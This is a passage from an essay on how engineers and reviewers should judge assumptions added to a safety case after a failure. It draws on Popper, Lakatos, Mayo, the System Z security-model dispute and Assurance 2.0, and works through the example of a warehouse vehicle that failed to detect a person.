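For the vehicle, r may well be close to 1. If the design is poor, the vehicle misses too many people even with a working camera, so a miss is no surprise. Dorling contrasts Newton's position with that of Marx, who predicted that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. Living standards rose, as nearly every rival theory would have led people to expect, so the result badly damaged Marx's theory whatever auxiliary assumption his followers blamed. The manufacturer is in Marx's position, because the obvious rival to "the design is good enough" is "the design is not good enough", which easily explains a miss.

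The details of the failure can change this. Suppose the vehicle saved its last few images before the miss, and they are completely white. Bad detection software is unlikely to produce white images, so r might be as low as 1/50. Then, even for the engineers who gave A a probability of 0.95, H falls only to 0.87, while A falls to about 0.04. The images let them blame A even though they had been confident in it. But r is a matter of judgement, so a reviewer should ask to see the images as well as the engineers' estimate.

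Even a failed prediction can support a hypothesis if other details of the result match it. Dorling describes the Einstein–de Haas experiment, which tested the idea that tiny circulating electric currents cause magnetism. The result was off by a factor of two but otherwise as expected. Physicists still accepted it as confirmation, because without the currents they would have had no reason to expect anything like it. Relativistic quantum mechanics later explained the discrepancy. A manufacturer could argue this way only if the failure closely matched its design's predictions in some other respect.

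### Why beliefs survive contrary evidence

Gershman, a psychologist, uses Strevens's formula to explain why people hold on to beliefs that the evidence seems to contradict. Anyone who starts with a strong belief in H and a weaker one in A ought to put most of the blame on A. They can therefore keep believing H without motivated reasoning, the tendency to believe what one would like to be true, which psychologists often use to explain such cases.

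One of his examples is a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about the same two fictional studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it does not. Both groups became more convinced of what they already believed. Jern and colleagues later showed that this need not be irrational. If readers suspect that researchers distort or select their findings, a study that contradicts their belief can increase that suspicion and leave the belief intact or even stronger.

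The model works only if the alternatives to A explain the failure well. Gershman argues that people tend to consider a few possible causes, each of which makes its effect nearly certain. When experimenters showed four-year-olds a cause that worked only some of the time, the children inferred that something hidden was blocking it. Engineers reason similarly when they look for a brightness at which the camera always fails. This habit often leads to discoveries, but it also makes people slow to accept that a system is simply unreliable.

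On this account, "ad hoc" just describes a hypothesis that was improbable beforehand but would make the observed result very likely. Good and bad ad hoc hypotheses differ only in how probable they were beforehand and how likely they make the result. An author can't keep inventing explanations indefinitely, because each new one needs an appreciable probability of its own before any of the failure can be attributed to it.

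Gershman argues only that a rational person could behave in this way, and leaves open whether people actually are rational in this sense. Mandelbaum thinks the evidence suggests that they are not, and that they revise beliefs as if to maintain a psychological immune system. Both accounts predict that the manufacturer's engineers would stand by their design, so we probably can't determine which account fits them by observing that they do.

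It is more useful to test the assumption blamed for a failure. Gershman recounts that in the 1920s Rutherford and Pettersson ran similar experiments to find out whether certain materials emit charged particles under radioactive bombardment. Pettersson's assistants saw flashes on a screen and Rutherford's did not, and each side could blame the other's observers. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick then tested Pettersson's assistants by having them watch the screen under conditions in which no particles could have been emitted. They reported flashes at the same rate as before.

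### Fitting the failure too closely

The formula doesn't depend on when anyone thought of the explanation, but many philosophers believe the timing matters. An author who fits a hypothesis to a known result *accommodates* it rather than predicting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) defines *predictivism* as the view that evidence confirms a theory more strongly when it was predicted than when it was accommodated. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, lists Leibniz, Huygens, Whewell, Peirce, Duhem and Popper among those who held that evidence known in advance supports a theory less.

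One explanation is overfitting, fitting a hypothesis so closely to the data that it picks up accidental features as well as real ones. Suppose the engineers measure the vehicle's stopping distance with five different loads. The true distance rises by about 10 centimetres for every 100 kilograms, but each measurement is off by a few centimetres. One engineer fits a straight line, which has two adjustable numbers. Another fits a curve with five adjustable numbers, which can pass through all five measurements exactly. They then try a sixth load.

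| Load (kg) | Measured distance (cm) | Straight line (cm) | Curve (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 107 | 110 | 107 |
| 200 | 124 | 120 | 124 |
| 300 | 128 | 130 | 128 |
| 400 | 143 | 140 | 143 |
| 500 | 148 | 150 | 148 |
| 600 (measured afterwards) | 161 | 160 | 77 |

The curve fits the first five measurements better than the line does, but it predicts that the vehicle will stop in about half the distance when carrying more weight. An engineer who relied on that prediction would brake too late and could hit someone. The curve had to fit the first five measurements, errors included, so its agreement with them was no evidence that it was right. Only the sixth measurement could show which engineer had found the real pattern.

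But the second engineer could have noticed the problem without a sixth measurement. A curve that passes exactly through the first four points predicts 193 centimetres at 500 kilograms, where the engineers had already measured 148. A straight line fitted to the same four points predicts about 154. This illustrates Hitchcock and Sober's suggestion, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, that accommodation is a defective method only when the people using it fail to guard against overfitting. They can guard against it by holding back some of the data or by keeping the number of adjustable parts small.

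After a single miss there are no data to hold back, so the engineers have to rely on keeping the explanation simple. Addition C has one adjustable number, the brightness at which the camera fails. A more complicated addition might state that the vehicle misses people when there is glare, the floor is wet, the person is wearing a grey jacket and the vehicle is turning left. This may fit the miss perfectly, but so would many other lists of conditions, and one miss isn't enough to determine which conditions belong on the list. The longer list is also more convenient for the manufacturer, because it implies that the vehicle will fail less often. But if glare alone caused the miss, the vehicle may next miss someone in a blue jacket, which the longer list wouldn't predict.

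### Would the test have exposed a mistake?

The philosopher Deborah Mayo rejects the Bayesian approach to the Duhem problem. In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), she discusses the Bayesians' claim that they can answer the questions Lakatos left open when he conceded that scientists can defend any core theory "progressively". She objects in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* that the Bayesian reconstruction does not show which hypothesis scientists ought to blame. The objection has some force here because, although engineers can use the formula to update their confidence, they supply the starting numbers, and the blame shifts from the camera to the design as P(A) goes from 0.6 to 0.95.

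She proposes a severity requirement instead, under which a test supports a claim only if it would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. The warehouse vehicle's clean log is a severe test of the claim about the rate under the test conditions, because a vehicle with a higher rate would almost certainly have missed someone. But if all the tests took place at midday, they could not have exposed a camera that fails in low sun. In that case, they did not test assumption A, and the engineers should not have given it 0.95 based on the log.

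An unusual reading at the time of a failure is weaker evidence of the cause if the engineers checked many quantities to find it. Suppose the vehicle records 20 quantities, such as brightness, floor temperature and battery level, and the engineers check whether any of them was in its most extreme 5 per cent at the time of the miss. If the quantities vary independently and none of them had anything to do with the miss, the chance that at least one looks unusual is still 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Unusually bright light is therefore weak evidence for glare if brightness was one of 20 quantities checked, and better evidence if the engineers checked only brightness.

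A reviewer who reads only "the light was unusually bright" cannot tell these situations apart. The lamp test avoids this problem because a camera that can cope with glare will probably keep working under the lamp, however the engineers came to suspect glare. The test is a severe one of whether glare blinds the camera, but a less severe one of whether glare caused the miss, since the camera could have that weakness and still have missed for another reason.

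### Does the timing itself matter?

Other philosophers deny that timing affects support. Keynes argued in 1921 that it makes no difference whether someone proposed a hypothesis before or after examining the evidence, and the Bayesian Colin Howson later took a similar position. If support depends only on the prior probabilities and on how likely each hypothesis makes the evidence, timing can't affect it. Although Worrall is interested in how scientists build their theories, he also denies that the order matters in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*. He argues that Maher, who defends a role for timing, never identifies a scientifically significant way in which the order counts.

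*State of the field* describes a case that seems to favour the predictivists, in which a scientist claims to have predicted data that she already had. Most people feel that her lie damages her results, and Gardner compared such a lie to fabricating data. If she gains credit by pretending to have made a prediction, then predictions seem to deserve more credit. Similarly, a manufacturer that backdated its glare hypothesis to the week before the miss would be deceiving its regulator about something important.

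Someone who thinks timing is irrelevant can still agree that the lie is serious, because the false date hides how the engineers found the hypothesis, how many others they tried and how much they had doubted the camera. On this view, a regulator who knew all of this could work out the support for the hypothesis without knowing the date. This seems right to me only if the regulator has complete information, which regulators seldom do.

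Timing gives the regulator indirect evidence about what it cannot see. If an engineer wrote "camera not tested in low sun" in a draft of the safety case a year before the miss, the doubt about assumption A is on record, and nobody can adjust it afterwards to suit the failure. An engineer who first writes this the day after the miss may have been just as doubtful all along, but the regulator has only the engineer's word for it.

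## Is narrowing a safety claim after a failure a legitimate repair?

If the manufacturer doubts its camera in low sun, it can adopt addition B and exclude low sun from the main claim without finding out what caused the miss. Popper would object that the narrower claim rules out fewer observations than the original. But engineers often limit their claims. A crane has a maximum load and a maximum wind speed, and stating these limits doesn't count against its designers.

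### Why engineers can accept a narrower claim

Scientists try to understand the world, while engineers try to change it. Staples (2014), in *Critical rationalism and engineering*, argues that engineers can therefore respond to failure in more ways than scientists can. Slightly simplified, he gives engineering theories this general form:

> If conditions E hold and the artefact fits design D, then it meets requirements R.

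In the manufacturer's original safety case, E covered the whole warehouse at any hour, and R allowed at most 1 miss in 1,000. Addition B excludes low sun from E and does not change D or R.

When an astronomer's prediction fails and the observation was sound, the theory has to change, because astronomers can't change the orbit of a planet such as Mercury. Engineers can often correct the artefact instead. In 1981, suspended walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed, killing people. The design showed single rods supporting two walkways, but the builders used pairs of rods, which doubled the load on the nuts under the higher walkway. An investigator who traces the collapse to the rods doesn't need to revise the theory of how much load a nut can bear.

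Sometimes the requirements are at fault. Staples retells Walter Vincenti's case study of aircraft handling. From 1911, theorists thought that slow oscillations in flight affected handling but quick ones did not, and designers wrote their specifications on that basis. In the 1930s, new aircraft met the specifications and still handled badly. Researchers then measured what pilots felt at the controls, and in 1943 the specifications were changed to cover the quick oscillations instead.

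Engineers also need less generality, because a theory has to cover only the conditions in which people will use the product. They can therefore keep using Newton's theory of gravity even though Mercury's orbit contradicts it. Popper concluded that engineers work with formulae they know to be false. Staples prefers to say that engineers use a version of the theory with a limited scope and approximate claims, and that this version need not be false within those limits.

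Each condition added to narrow a theory still makes it harder to use. Staples expects engineers to eventually drop a heavily qualified theory if a simpler one has passed the same tests.

He also argues that a rescue that only disqualifies past counterexamples, without constraining future predictions, is unsound in engineering as well as in science, because it improves nobody's knowledge. If the manufacturer wrote that its claim holds "except in aisle 7 on the afternoon of 14 January", that would excuse the miss without changing what anyone should expect tomorrow. A restriction can also be too vague. If nobody says how low "low sun" is, the manufacturer can stretch the phrase to cover the next miss too.

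### What each response commits its author to

Staples sorts responses to a failure by whether the engineers change the requirements, the artefact or the theory. A finer classification shows more clearly what the manufacturer commits to with each response.

| Response | Example | What it commits the manufacturer to |
|---|---|---|
| Change the system | Fit a filter to the camera | The altered vehicle meets the claim, and the filter causes no new misses, for instance in dim light |
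| Restrict the operating conditions | Stop the vehicle in low sun | The vehicle really does stop then, and the old claim holds at all other times |
| Identify a cause | Glare blinded the camera | The same glare will blind the camera again |
| Reclassify the event | The person climbed down from a shelf, which is not "stepping into the path" | The same definition applies to every other event, including the tests that the vehicle passed |
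| Revise a probability | Expect 1 miss in 2,000 instead of 1 in 5,000 | Future logs will show misses at about the new rate |
| Relax the acceptance criterion | Allow 1 miss in 500 | The people at risk have good reason to accept twice as many misses |

Only changing the system or restricting its use directly affects what happens in the warehouse, because the other responses just change the document, at least until somebody acts on them.

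Reclassifying the event is probably the easiest response to abuse, because authors tend to apply the new definition only to the failure. If climbing down from a shelf doesn't count, the engineers must also remove any tests that included it from the 4,603 clean ones. If that removes 600 tests, the remaining 4,003 support the claim with about 98 per cent confidence instead of 99, so even an honest reclassification weakens the safety case a little.

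Relaxing the criterion is different in kind, since no observation of the vehicle can show that 1 in 500 is too many. Engineers sometimes discover that a requirement is infeasible and have to adapt it. But as Rushby (2017) points out in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, regulators, insurers and other stakeholders generally set the threshold of acceptable risk. The manufacturer can propose a new threshold to them, but if it adopted one alone, it would be assessing its own work.

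A manufacturer can combine several responses. In Addition C, it identifies a cause and changes the system. Staples describes a similar strategy, using Laymon's example of engineers who reduce the friction or mass of a suspension system so that it behaves more like the idealised theory. The filter likewise helps make the old assumption about the camera true. Addition A is a probability revision of zero, since the engineers consider the miss and leave their estimate unchanged.

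### Redefining the counterexample or stating the condition

Mathematicians face a version of the same choice, which Lakatos explored in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976). His main example is Euler's formula for polyhedra, solids with flat faces:

> corners − edges + faces = 2

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, so it satisfies Euler's formula, corners − edges + faces = 2. A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has twice as many of each, so the result is 4 and the formula fails.

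A defender of the formula can reply that a hollow cube isn't a real polyhedron. Lakatos called this *monster-barring*. It saves the formula by redefining "polyhedron", and the defender can do it again for the next counterexample without learning why the formula failed.

The alternative is to go back to the proof. A well-known proof removes one face of the solid and stretches the rest of the surface flat. This works for an ordinary cube but not for the hollow one, because removing an outer face leaves the surface of the hollow closed. So the proof relied on an unstated condition, that the surface can be flattened in this way. Lakatos called writing this condition into the theorem *lemma incorporation*. The theorem now covers fewer solids, but a mathematician can tell whether a new solid meets the condition before counting its corners.

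For the vehicle, monster-barring would mean deciding that the person it failed to detect was not really in its path. Lemma incorporation would mean finding the step of the safety case that failed and stating the condition it depends on, for example that the claim holds while the light at the lens stays below the level that blinds the camera.

Addition B falls between the two. It openly narrows the claim, but it excludes only the circumstances of the miss, not every case that violates the same condition. If glare was the cause, the headlights of a lorry at the loading dock might blind the camera at midnight, which addition B doesn't exclude. Mathematicians could similarly restrict Euler's formula to convex solids, which have no dents or holes. The restricted formula is true, but it leaves out many other solids that obey the formula and doesn't explain why the hollow cube violates it.

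### The dispute over System Z

Computer security has a well-documented argument about whether a condition was part of a claim all along. In the 1970s Bell and LaPadula developed a mathematical model of security for computers that hold military secrets. Every user or program has a clearance, and every file has a classification. Leaving aside some exceptions for trusted programs, a state of the computer is secure if it meets these conditions:

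- Nobody is reading a file classified above their clearance.
- Nobody who is reading a file at one level is also writing to a file at a lower level.
- A table of permissions allows every access.

A system is secure if all its states are secure. Bell and LaPadula also stated a "Basic Security Theorem", which is roughly that a system stays secure if it starts in a secure state and no step adds or keeps an access that breaks the conditions.

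The Basic Security Theorem can't show that Bell and LaPadula's definition of a secure state is a good one, though some people took it as a reason to trust their model. The theorem can be proved for almost any definition. In 1985 McLean, in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*, proved it for a model that reverses one of their conditions and so lets users copy secret information into unclassified files.

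He then found a counterexample to the definition itself. *Reasoning About Security Models* (McLean, 1987) describes System Z, which has only one type of action. Whenever a user asks for access to a file, the system downgrades every user and every file to the lowest level, records the permission in the table and grants the access. Each state meets all the conditions because no file is above anyone's clearance once everything is at the lowest level, but any user can now read any file.

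Some of the model's defenders replied that it implicitly contained a "tranquility principle", which forbids changing the classification of a file in use and so excludes System Z. McLean answered that the principle doesn't appear in the 1976 report on the model, and that one of the report's example rules violates it. He also thought that a model that allowed no exceptions to the principle would be too restrictive for practical use. Staples, following MacKenzie, describes some of the reactions to System Z as attempts at monster-barring.

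Bell (1988), in *Concerning “Modeling” of Computer Security*, gave a better defence. He wrote that the model had never been presented as capturing everything people mean by security, only three aspects of it. Anyone who wants to exclude System Z can add tranquility to the definition, in a strong form (classifications never change after the start) or a weak form (they change only when an authorised user asks). He also noted that a 1973 report on the model had included tranquility. If so, he and McLean may both have been right about the documents, and tranquility may have dropped out between versions.

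Bell doubted that everyone would want the strong form. Some military users carry computers near the front line and need a function that destroys all sensitive information if capture is imminent. The function overwrites every file and then marks the empty files unclassified, which downgrades them all at once, much as System Z does. The designers should restrict when this function can run instead of forbidding it.

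Bell's defence concedes a good deal, because a system can satisfy a definition that covers only three aspects of security and still give every secret away. A buyer therefore needs to know what the definition leaves out. *The Foundations of Computer Security* sides with McLean and adds that the US government's criteria for evaluating trusted computers used the same inadequate definition. McLean objected most strongly to assumptions "which everybody knows about" when people disagreed about what they were. He expected practitioners to retire, others to forget the assumptions, and someone to rediscover them when a new system failed.

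His own repair shows that stating the missing condition can take more than one attempt. He proposed rules for changes between states that let a clearance or classification change only if this creates no conflict with the files in use. He admitted these rules were still too lax, because they allowed a user's clearance to rise whenever that user had no files open.

### Three questions about a scope restriction

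A restriction such as addition B can't earn its place by predicting something new about the vehicle's ability to detect people. If the vehicle misses at most 1 in 1,000 people at any hour, it follows that it misses at most 1 in 1,000 when the sun is not low. A reviewer therefore has to ask what the restriction does in practice:

- Can people observe the boundary while the system is operating?
- Does anything enforce it?
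- Does the remaining claim still cover the real use?

As worded, Addition B has no observable boundary, because "low sun" has no number attached. If the vehicle misses someone when the sun is 20 degrees above the horizon, the manufacturer can decide afterwards whether that was low. If the wording were "below 15 degrees" instead, the manufacturer and its critics would have to agree in advance on which misses count, because anyone can work out the sun's height from the date, time and location. A light meter beside the camera would be better still, since it would also respond to clouds and headlights.

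The wording also doesn't ensure that the vehicle stops. Staples describes how the conditions engineers assume become instructions that users learn from manuals and training and must be willing to accept, and a shift manager with a lorry waiting may not be willing. Aviation has stronger means of enforcement. Rushby notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration issues directives requiring airlines to correct a fault or work around it, and that it can ground a whole fleet, as it did with the Boeing 787 in January 2013 because of battery problems. The manufacturer could program the vehicle not to move in low sun. Addition B would then have a new consequence after all, since one photograph of the vehicle moving with the sun at 10 degrees would prove the safety case wrong.

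Whether the remaining claim covers the real use depends on the site. If the warehouse is in Manchester, the midwinter sun climbs to only about 13 degrees, and for about seven weeks it never gets above 15. The vehicle would have to stand still during daylight for that whole period. Staples says that when a narrowed theory can no longer justify the claim that the artefact meets its requirements, engineers need a different response. A warehouse that has to move pallets in December is in that position. Its staff would have to use forklift trucks instead, which the vehicle's safety case does not cover.

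A light meter that stops the vehicle above a stated brightness would make the boundary observable and enforce it. It might also let the vehicle work through most of December, because the light in the aisles may never reach that level on an overcast day. But to set the meter, somebody has to measure how much light the camera can tolerate. That measurement would give the manufacturer most of what it needs to test addition C.

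## How can a reviewer test an added assumption step by step?

Suppose the manufacturer fits the filter and sends its regulator a revised safety case containing addition C. The reviewer has the new document, perhaps the old one, and many possible questions, some of which depend on the answers to others. A sensible order is:

1. Recover the argument as it stood before the failure.
2. List everything that has changed since.
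3. Classify each change.
4. Work out what the new argument forbids that the old one allowed.
5. Separate the evidence that went into the addition from the evidence that came later.
6. Write down, before any further tests, what result would refute the addition.
7. Trace which other claims relied on the assumption that the addition replaces.
8. Write the strongest counterargument and record what remains unanswered.

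Steps 1, 2 and 7 adapt a process from Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*. Step 8 comes mainly from Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases and arguing against them. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) develop it in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*. Step 3 uses the six responses to a failure that extend Staples's classification. Steps 4 to 6 turn the criteria of Popper, Worrall and Mayo into instructions, although engineers already do part of step 6 when they monitor a system in service. The combination is new, and nobody has tried it as a whole.

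### Comparing the two versions

Kelly and McDermid record the configuration of a safety case in the way engineers record all of a machine's parts and how they fit together on a given date. The configuration consists of the requirements, argument, evidence and context, along with the links between them. They draw it as a diagram in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), where one kind of arrow connects a claim to whatever supports it and another connects a claim to its context, including its assumptions. A reviewer who has such a diagram from before the failure can compare it with the new one.

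Often no such diagram exists. Kelly and McDermid, who discussed the problem with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce, found that many authors take the context for granted and leave assumptions unstated. Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat point out in *Using Sensitivity Analysis to Facilitate The Maintenance of Safety Cases* that changes often come years after a system enters service. This delay makes the problem worse. The reviewer then has to reconstruct the old argument from test plans, manuals and correspondence.

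Even if the manufacturer's first safety case never mentioned light, it claimed that the vehicle was safe at any hour and relied on midday tests, so it needed the assumption that the camera works in all the site's lighting. The reviewer should mark this assumption as a reconstruction, because the manufacturer may deny having made it. The dispute over System Z was partly about whether a condition that no longer appeared in the document had been there all along.

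A reviewer can tell where to look from the failure itself. *Failure Analysis and the Safety-Case Lifecycle* (Greenwell, Strunk and Knight, 2004) proposes using failures to find flaws in the safety argument as well as in the equipment, and illustrates this with the failure history of an air-traffic-control safety system.

The list of changes should include those that the authors don't present as changes. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, discuss what happens when a critic finds that an assumption is missing. The authors can supply it, preferably with evidence, and Bloomfield and Rushby call this "an addition rather than a change", which is simpler to manage. That is true of the diagram, because the existing boxes stay where they are. But a new assumption can alter what a claim covers without altering a word of the claim. Addition B could enter the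 safety case as one more line in a list of assumptions, "the sun is not low", while the main claim keeps its old wording. To catch this, the reviewer can write out the claim with its assumptions included:

Before the assumption was added, the safety case claimed that the vehicle misses at most 1 in 1,000 people at any hour. The claim now excludes times when the sun is low.

Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest that, when a criticism succeeds, a safety case's developers might keep the original case and create the adjusted one as a branch of it. A manufacturer that did this would spare its reviewer much of the work described so far.

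The reviewer can then classify the changes to decide what to check, such as the boundary of a scope restriction or whether an alleged cause reproduces the failure.

### What the addition puts at risk

Kelly and McDermid offer three questions to engineers who want to repair a damaged argument: would the safety argument hold if they weakened the requirements, restricted the context, or found more evidence? This is a reasonable way to look for a repair, but a patch can also pass this test. Simply adding Addition B, for example, makes the argument hold again. The reviewer therefore also has to ask what the addition puts at risk.

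The reviewer needs two lists, one of outcomes that only the new argument rules out and one of outcomes that only the old argument ruled out. Addition C newly rules out a usable image from an unfiltered camera above the stated brightness. It also rules out glare blinding a camera that has the filter. But it allows an unfiltered camera to go blind, which the old safety case ruled out. Addition B allows any number of misses in low sun and rules out nothing new about detection. For addition A, both lists are empty.

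Next comes the evidence. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby want authors to consider how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false, as well as how likely it would be if the claim were true. One measure they suggest, which they attribute to Good, is

> log [ P(evidence, if the claim is true) / P(evidence, if the claim is false) ]

Midday tests could not have revealed whether low sun blinds the camera, so for the claim that the camera works in all the site's lighting, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. A lamp test is more informative. Suppose a camera that glare can blind fails the test 95 per cent of the time, and a camera that copes with glare fails it 5 per cent of the time. A failure then favours the glare explanation by a ratio of 19, which has a base-10 logarithm of about 1.3. Assurance 2.0 doesn't insist on actual numbers, and a reviewer will notice the problem just by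 asking whether the midday tests could have revealed the fault.

The measure does not reflect how the engineers arrived at the addition, so the reviewer should also follow Worrall and separate the evidence the engineers used to construct it from the evidence they obtained afterwards. If dated records are missing, it is safer to assume that the engineers used all the evidence they had.

### Saying in advance what would refute it

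Addition C says that glare is the cause and that the filter is the cure. As a repair, it also assumes that the filter does no harm. The manufacturer and the reviewer could agree on a refuting result for each part before anyone runs a test:

| Test | Result that would refute addition C |
|---|---|
| Bright lamp, no filter | The camera still produces a usable image above the stated brightness |
| Lamp as bright as the low sun, filter fitted | The camera goes blind |
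| Dim aisle, filter fitted | The vehicle misses a dummy at least once in 50 runs |

A miss in dim light would refute addition C as a repair, since glare couldn't cause a miss in a dark aisle. The manufacturer could still be right that glare caused the miss that winter afternoon but wrong about the remedy, because a filter that dims the sun also dims everything else.

The agreement must specify the number of runs because the main claim allows some misses. If the vehicle meets the limit of 1 in 1,000 in dim light, the chance of any miss in 50 runs is at most about 5 per cent. If the filter makes the vehicle miss 1 person in 20, the test has a 92 per cent chance of exposing this. But if it misses 1 in 200, five times the limit, the chance is only 22 per cent. One miss would therefore be a good reason to reject the repair, but even 50 runs without a miss would only weakly support accepting it.

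The agreement should also cover the likely excuses. After a miss in the dim aisle, someone will probably blame a dirty filter. They may be right, but this would be another added assumption, made to protect the previous one. If a technician cleans the filter and signs for it before each run, that excuse won't be available.

Even addition A can be refuted. The engineers can drive the vehicle at a dummy 50 times in the same aisle and light. The vehicle should stop every time or nearly every time if the miss was a one-off, but fail to detect the dummy on most runs if glare blinded the camera. The manufacturer can do this in a couple of days, given the right weather or a strong lamp, so it has little excuse for calling the miss a one-off without running this test.

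Tests done before the vehicle returns to service can't detect an assumption that becomes false later. Kelly and McDermid describe a warning alarm in a train cab. The safety argument assumes that drivers respond to the alarm, but if it sounds more often than necessary, they may learn to cancel it without thinking. The assumption would then be false even though neither the equipment nor the safety case had changed.

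Jaradat (2018), in *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases*, proposes a way to detect such changes. Engineers write "safety contracts" that record thresholds for selected safety requirements, then compare the thresholds with data from the system in operation. For the vehicle, a contract might set the maximum light that should reach the lens through the filter. A light meter behind the filter could then detect a breach, so the manufacturer would learn that its assumption was false without waiting for another miss.

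This works only for quantities that somebody has thought to measure. A light meter would not detect the cause if the next misses were due to dust. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) similarly wants developers to identify possible challenges to a safety case during design, partly so that they know what to monitor once the system is running.

### Tracing what else relied on the old assumption

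The assumption that the camera works in all the site's lighting probably supported other claims besides the one about people. Suppose the vehicle uses the same camera to follow the lanes painted on the floor and to avoid fallen pallets. If glare can blind the camera, the claims about lanes and pallets are also in doubt, even though no vehicle has yet left its lane.

Kelly and McDermid have rules for finding such claims in a GSN diagram. If a claim or a piece of evidence changes, the engineer checks whatever it supports, whatever supports it and the context it depends on. Changing an assumption has wider effects because lower claims inherit it, so the engineer checks every claim that cites it and everything beneath those claims, then follows the effects upwards from each.

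Their worked example is the trip system of a nuclear reactor, which must respond within 5 seconds. One branch of the argument relies on an analysis of the program code, which gave a worst-case response time of 2.7 seconds, and another relies on tests. After the safety case is accepted, someone discovers a flaw in the analysis tool. This undermines the 2.7-second figure and casts doubt on the claim that the system meets the 5-second limit, but the tests still support that claim, with some margin.

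The engineers could accept a weaker argument, postpone the repair or repeat the analysis with a corrected tool. Kelly and McDermid think repeating the analysis is probably best. If the new worst case were 2.9 seconds, the engineers would have to correct the old figure, but the claim it supports could stand. They would also have to check that an older assumption about how long each instruction takes still held for the new analysis.

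Kelly and McDermid compare the margin in such an argument to the crumple zone of a car, because it absorbs damage that would otherwise reach the main claim. The argument for the warehouse vehicle has no margin, since its 4,603 tests were only just enough for 99 per cent confidence.

The repair can also do damage, and Kelly and McDermid say that engineers should trace its effects in the same way as those of the original problem. In the case of addition C, the vehicle that passed the 4,603 tests had no filter. The safety case assumed that the tested vehicle was the same as the vehicle in service, and the repair has made this false. The manufacturer now has to argue that the filter makes no difference in ordinary light. It may be able to do so, but the original log isn't enough evidence.

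The rules are deliberately pessimistic, so they also flag claims that are in no danger. An engineer has to decide which flagged claims to ignore, and Kelly and McDermid recommend recording the reason whenever the engineer decides that a change has no impact. A reviewer short of time could start with these reasons, since a wrong one can hide the change's effect on everything that depends on the dismissed claim.

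Kelly and McDermid acknowledge that the method has limits. It follows only the links in the diagram, which may not match the full safety case. It also leaves out some links between pieces of evidence, as when one analysis takes its failure rates from another, so engineers have to record those separately. Kelly and McDermid add that software support is vital for all but trivially simple examples. If the reviewer failed to recover an assumption at the start, the diagram also has no arrows leading to it.

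### Arguing the other side

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is. Hawkins therefore asks developers to challenge each level of the argument as they write it, before any independent reviewer sees it. His example is an insulin pump whose hazard log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Experience with earlier pumps then shows that some patients are allergic to the materials.

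The developers add allergic reactions to the log. If the log lacked one hazard, it may lack others, so Hawkins also calls for an argument that the search for hazards was thorough and a system for users to report new ones. Similarly, since the warehouse vehicle's manufacturer found that its tests left out low sun, it should look for other conditions they left out, such as dust on the lens or a power cut.

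Assurance 2.0 has stricter rules for handling challenges. Someone who suspects a problem attaches a doubt to that part of the argument. Once investigated, the doubt becomes a developed defeater, with its own argument and evidence. If the defeater turns out to be right, it is *sustained*, and the authors must deal with it. They can keep a *refuted* defeater, one that turns out to be wrong, as a comment for later readers with the same worry.

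Even before anyone investigates a doubt, the claim it affects becomes "unsupported", and so does every claim above that one, up to the main claim. An unsupported claim may still be true. If an argument that a vehicle is safe depends on a working camera and the camera doesn't work, the argument no longer shows that the vehicle is safe. Inferring that the vehicle is unsafe would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent.

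In Assurance 2.0, a statement that is labelled as an assumption and given a justification counts as true until someone attaches a defeater. So if the manufacturer enters "the miss was a one-off" as an assumption, it is up to the reviewer to challenge it.

In a related example from Bloomfield and Rushby, the designers of a system that can withstand two faults may write either that no more than two will occur or that more than two might. Both statements concern the same gap, but Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the second, recorded as an unresolved defeater, because it admits the problem more openly. By the same reasoning, the manufacturer should write "the miss may happen again" and leave the doubt open until it has repeated the run.

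A manufacturer can't resolve a doubt about a safety case just by contradicting it. If the reviewer writes "it was not a one-off" and the manufacturer replies "it is false that it was not a one-off", the reply only repeats the original claim that it was a one-off. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby accept a chain of objections only if each raises a different concern, and they prefer replies that attack a particular step in the argument for the objection.

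A reviewer can also argue for the negation of a claim, using what Assurance 2.0 calls an *exact defeater*. In *eliminative argumentation*, which Weinstock, Goodenough and Klein developed from an idea of Francis Bacon's, the whole safety case takes this form. The people writing it start from the claim "the system is unsafe", list the reasons why it might be and try to refute each one.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby use a newly installed electric light to show why such a list is hard to complete. One might argue that the light is fine because the bulb, the switch and the wiring all work. This argument covers only whether they work now, so a critic can object that any of the three might soon fail.

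Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer an argument that a system is safe to an argument that it is not unsafe. But they recommend building the opposite case, a *countercase*, when people are unpersuaded by a part of the argument that someone else has supplied. This is the position of a reviewer who has received addition C. A countercase might run as follows:

The software fails to recognise people with strong light behind them. The aisle was never bright enough to blind the camera. So the filter leaves the fault in place and makes every image darker.

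The reviewer doesn't have to believe this. Its use is that it shows which evidence would decide the matter. If the vehicle's last images before the miss are completely white, the countercase is in trouble. If they show the outline of a person, addition C is. A lamp test can't settle it, because it shows only whether glare can blind the camera. (Reviewers who want to check the reasoning in the other direction can use *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues.)

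Some doubts will remain, and Bloomfield and Rushby sort them into three grades. A significant doubt poses too much risk by itself, so the safety case's authors must remove or reduce it. Minor doubts are tolerable alone but not in large numbers; ten might be acceptable but a hundred might not. Negligible doubts are tolerable even together. The minor grade is useful for additions like A. A regulator might accept one unexplained miss as a minor doubt, but it should keep count, because by the time a manufacturer reports a sixth "one-off" miss, the misses are recurring and should be treated as a failure rate.

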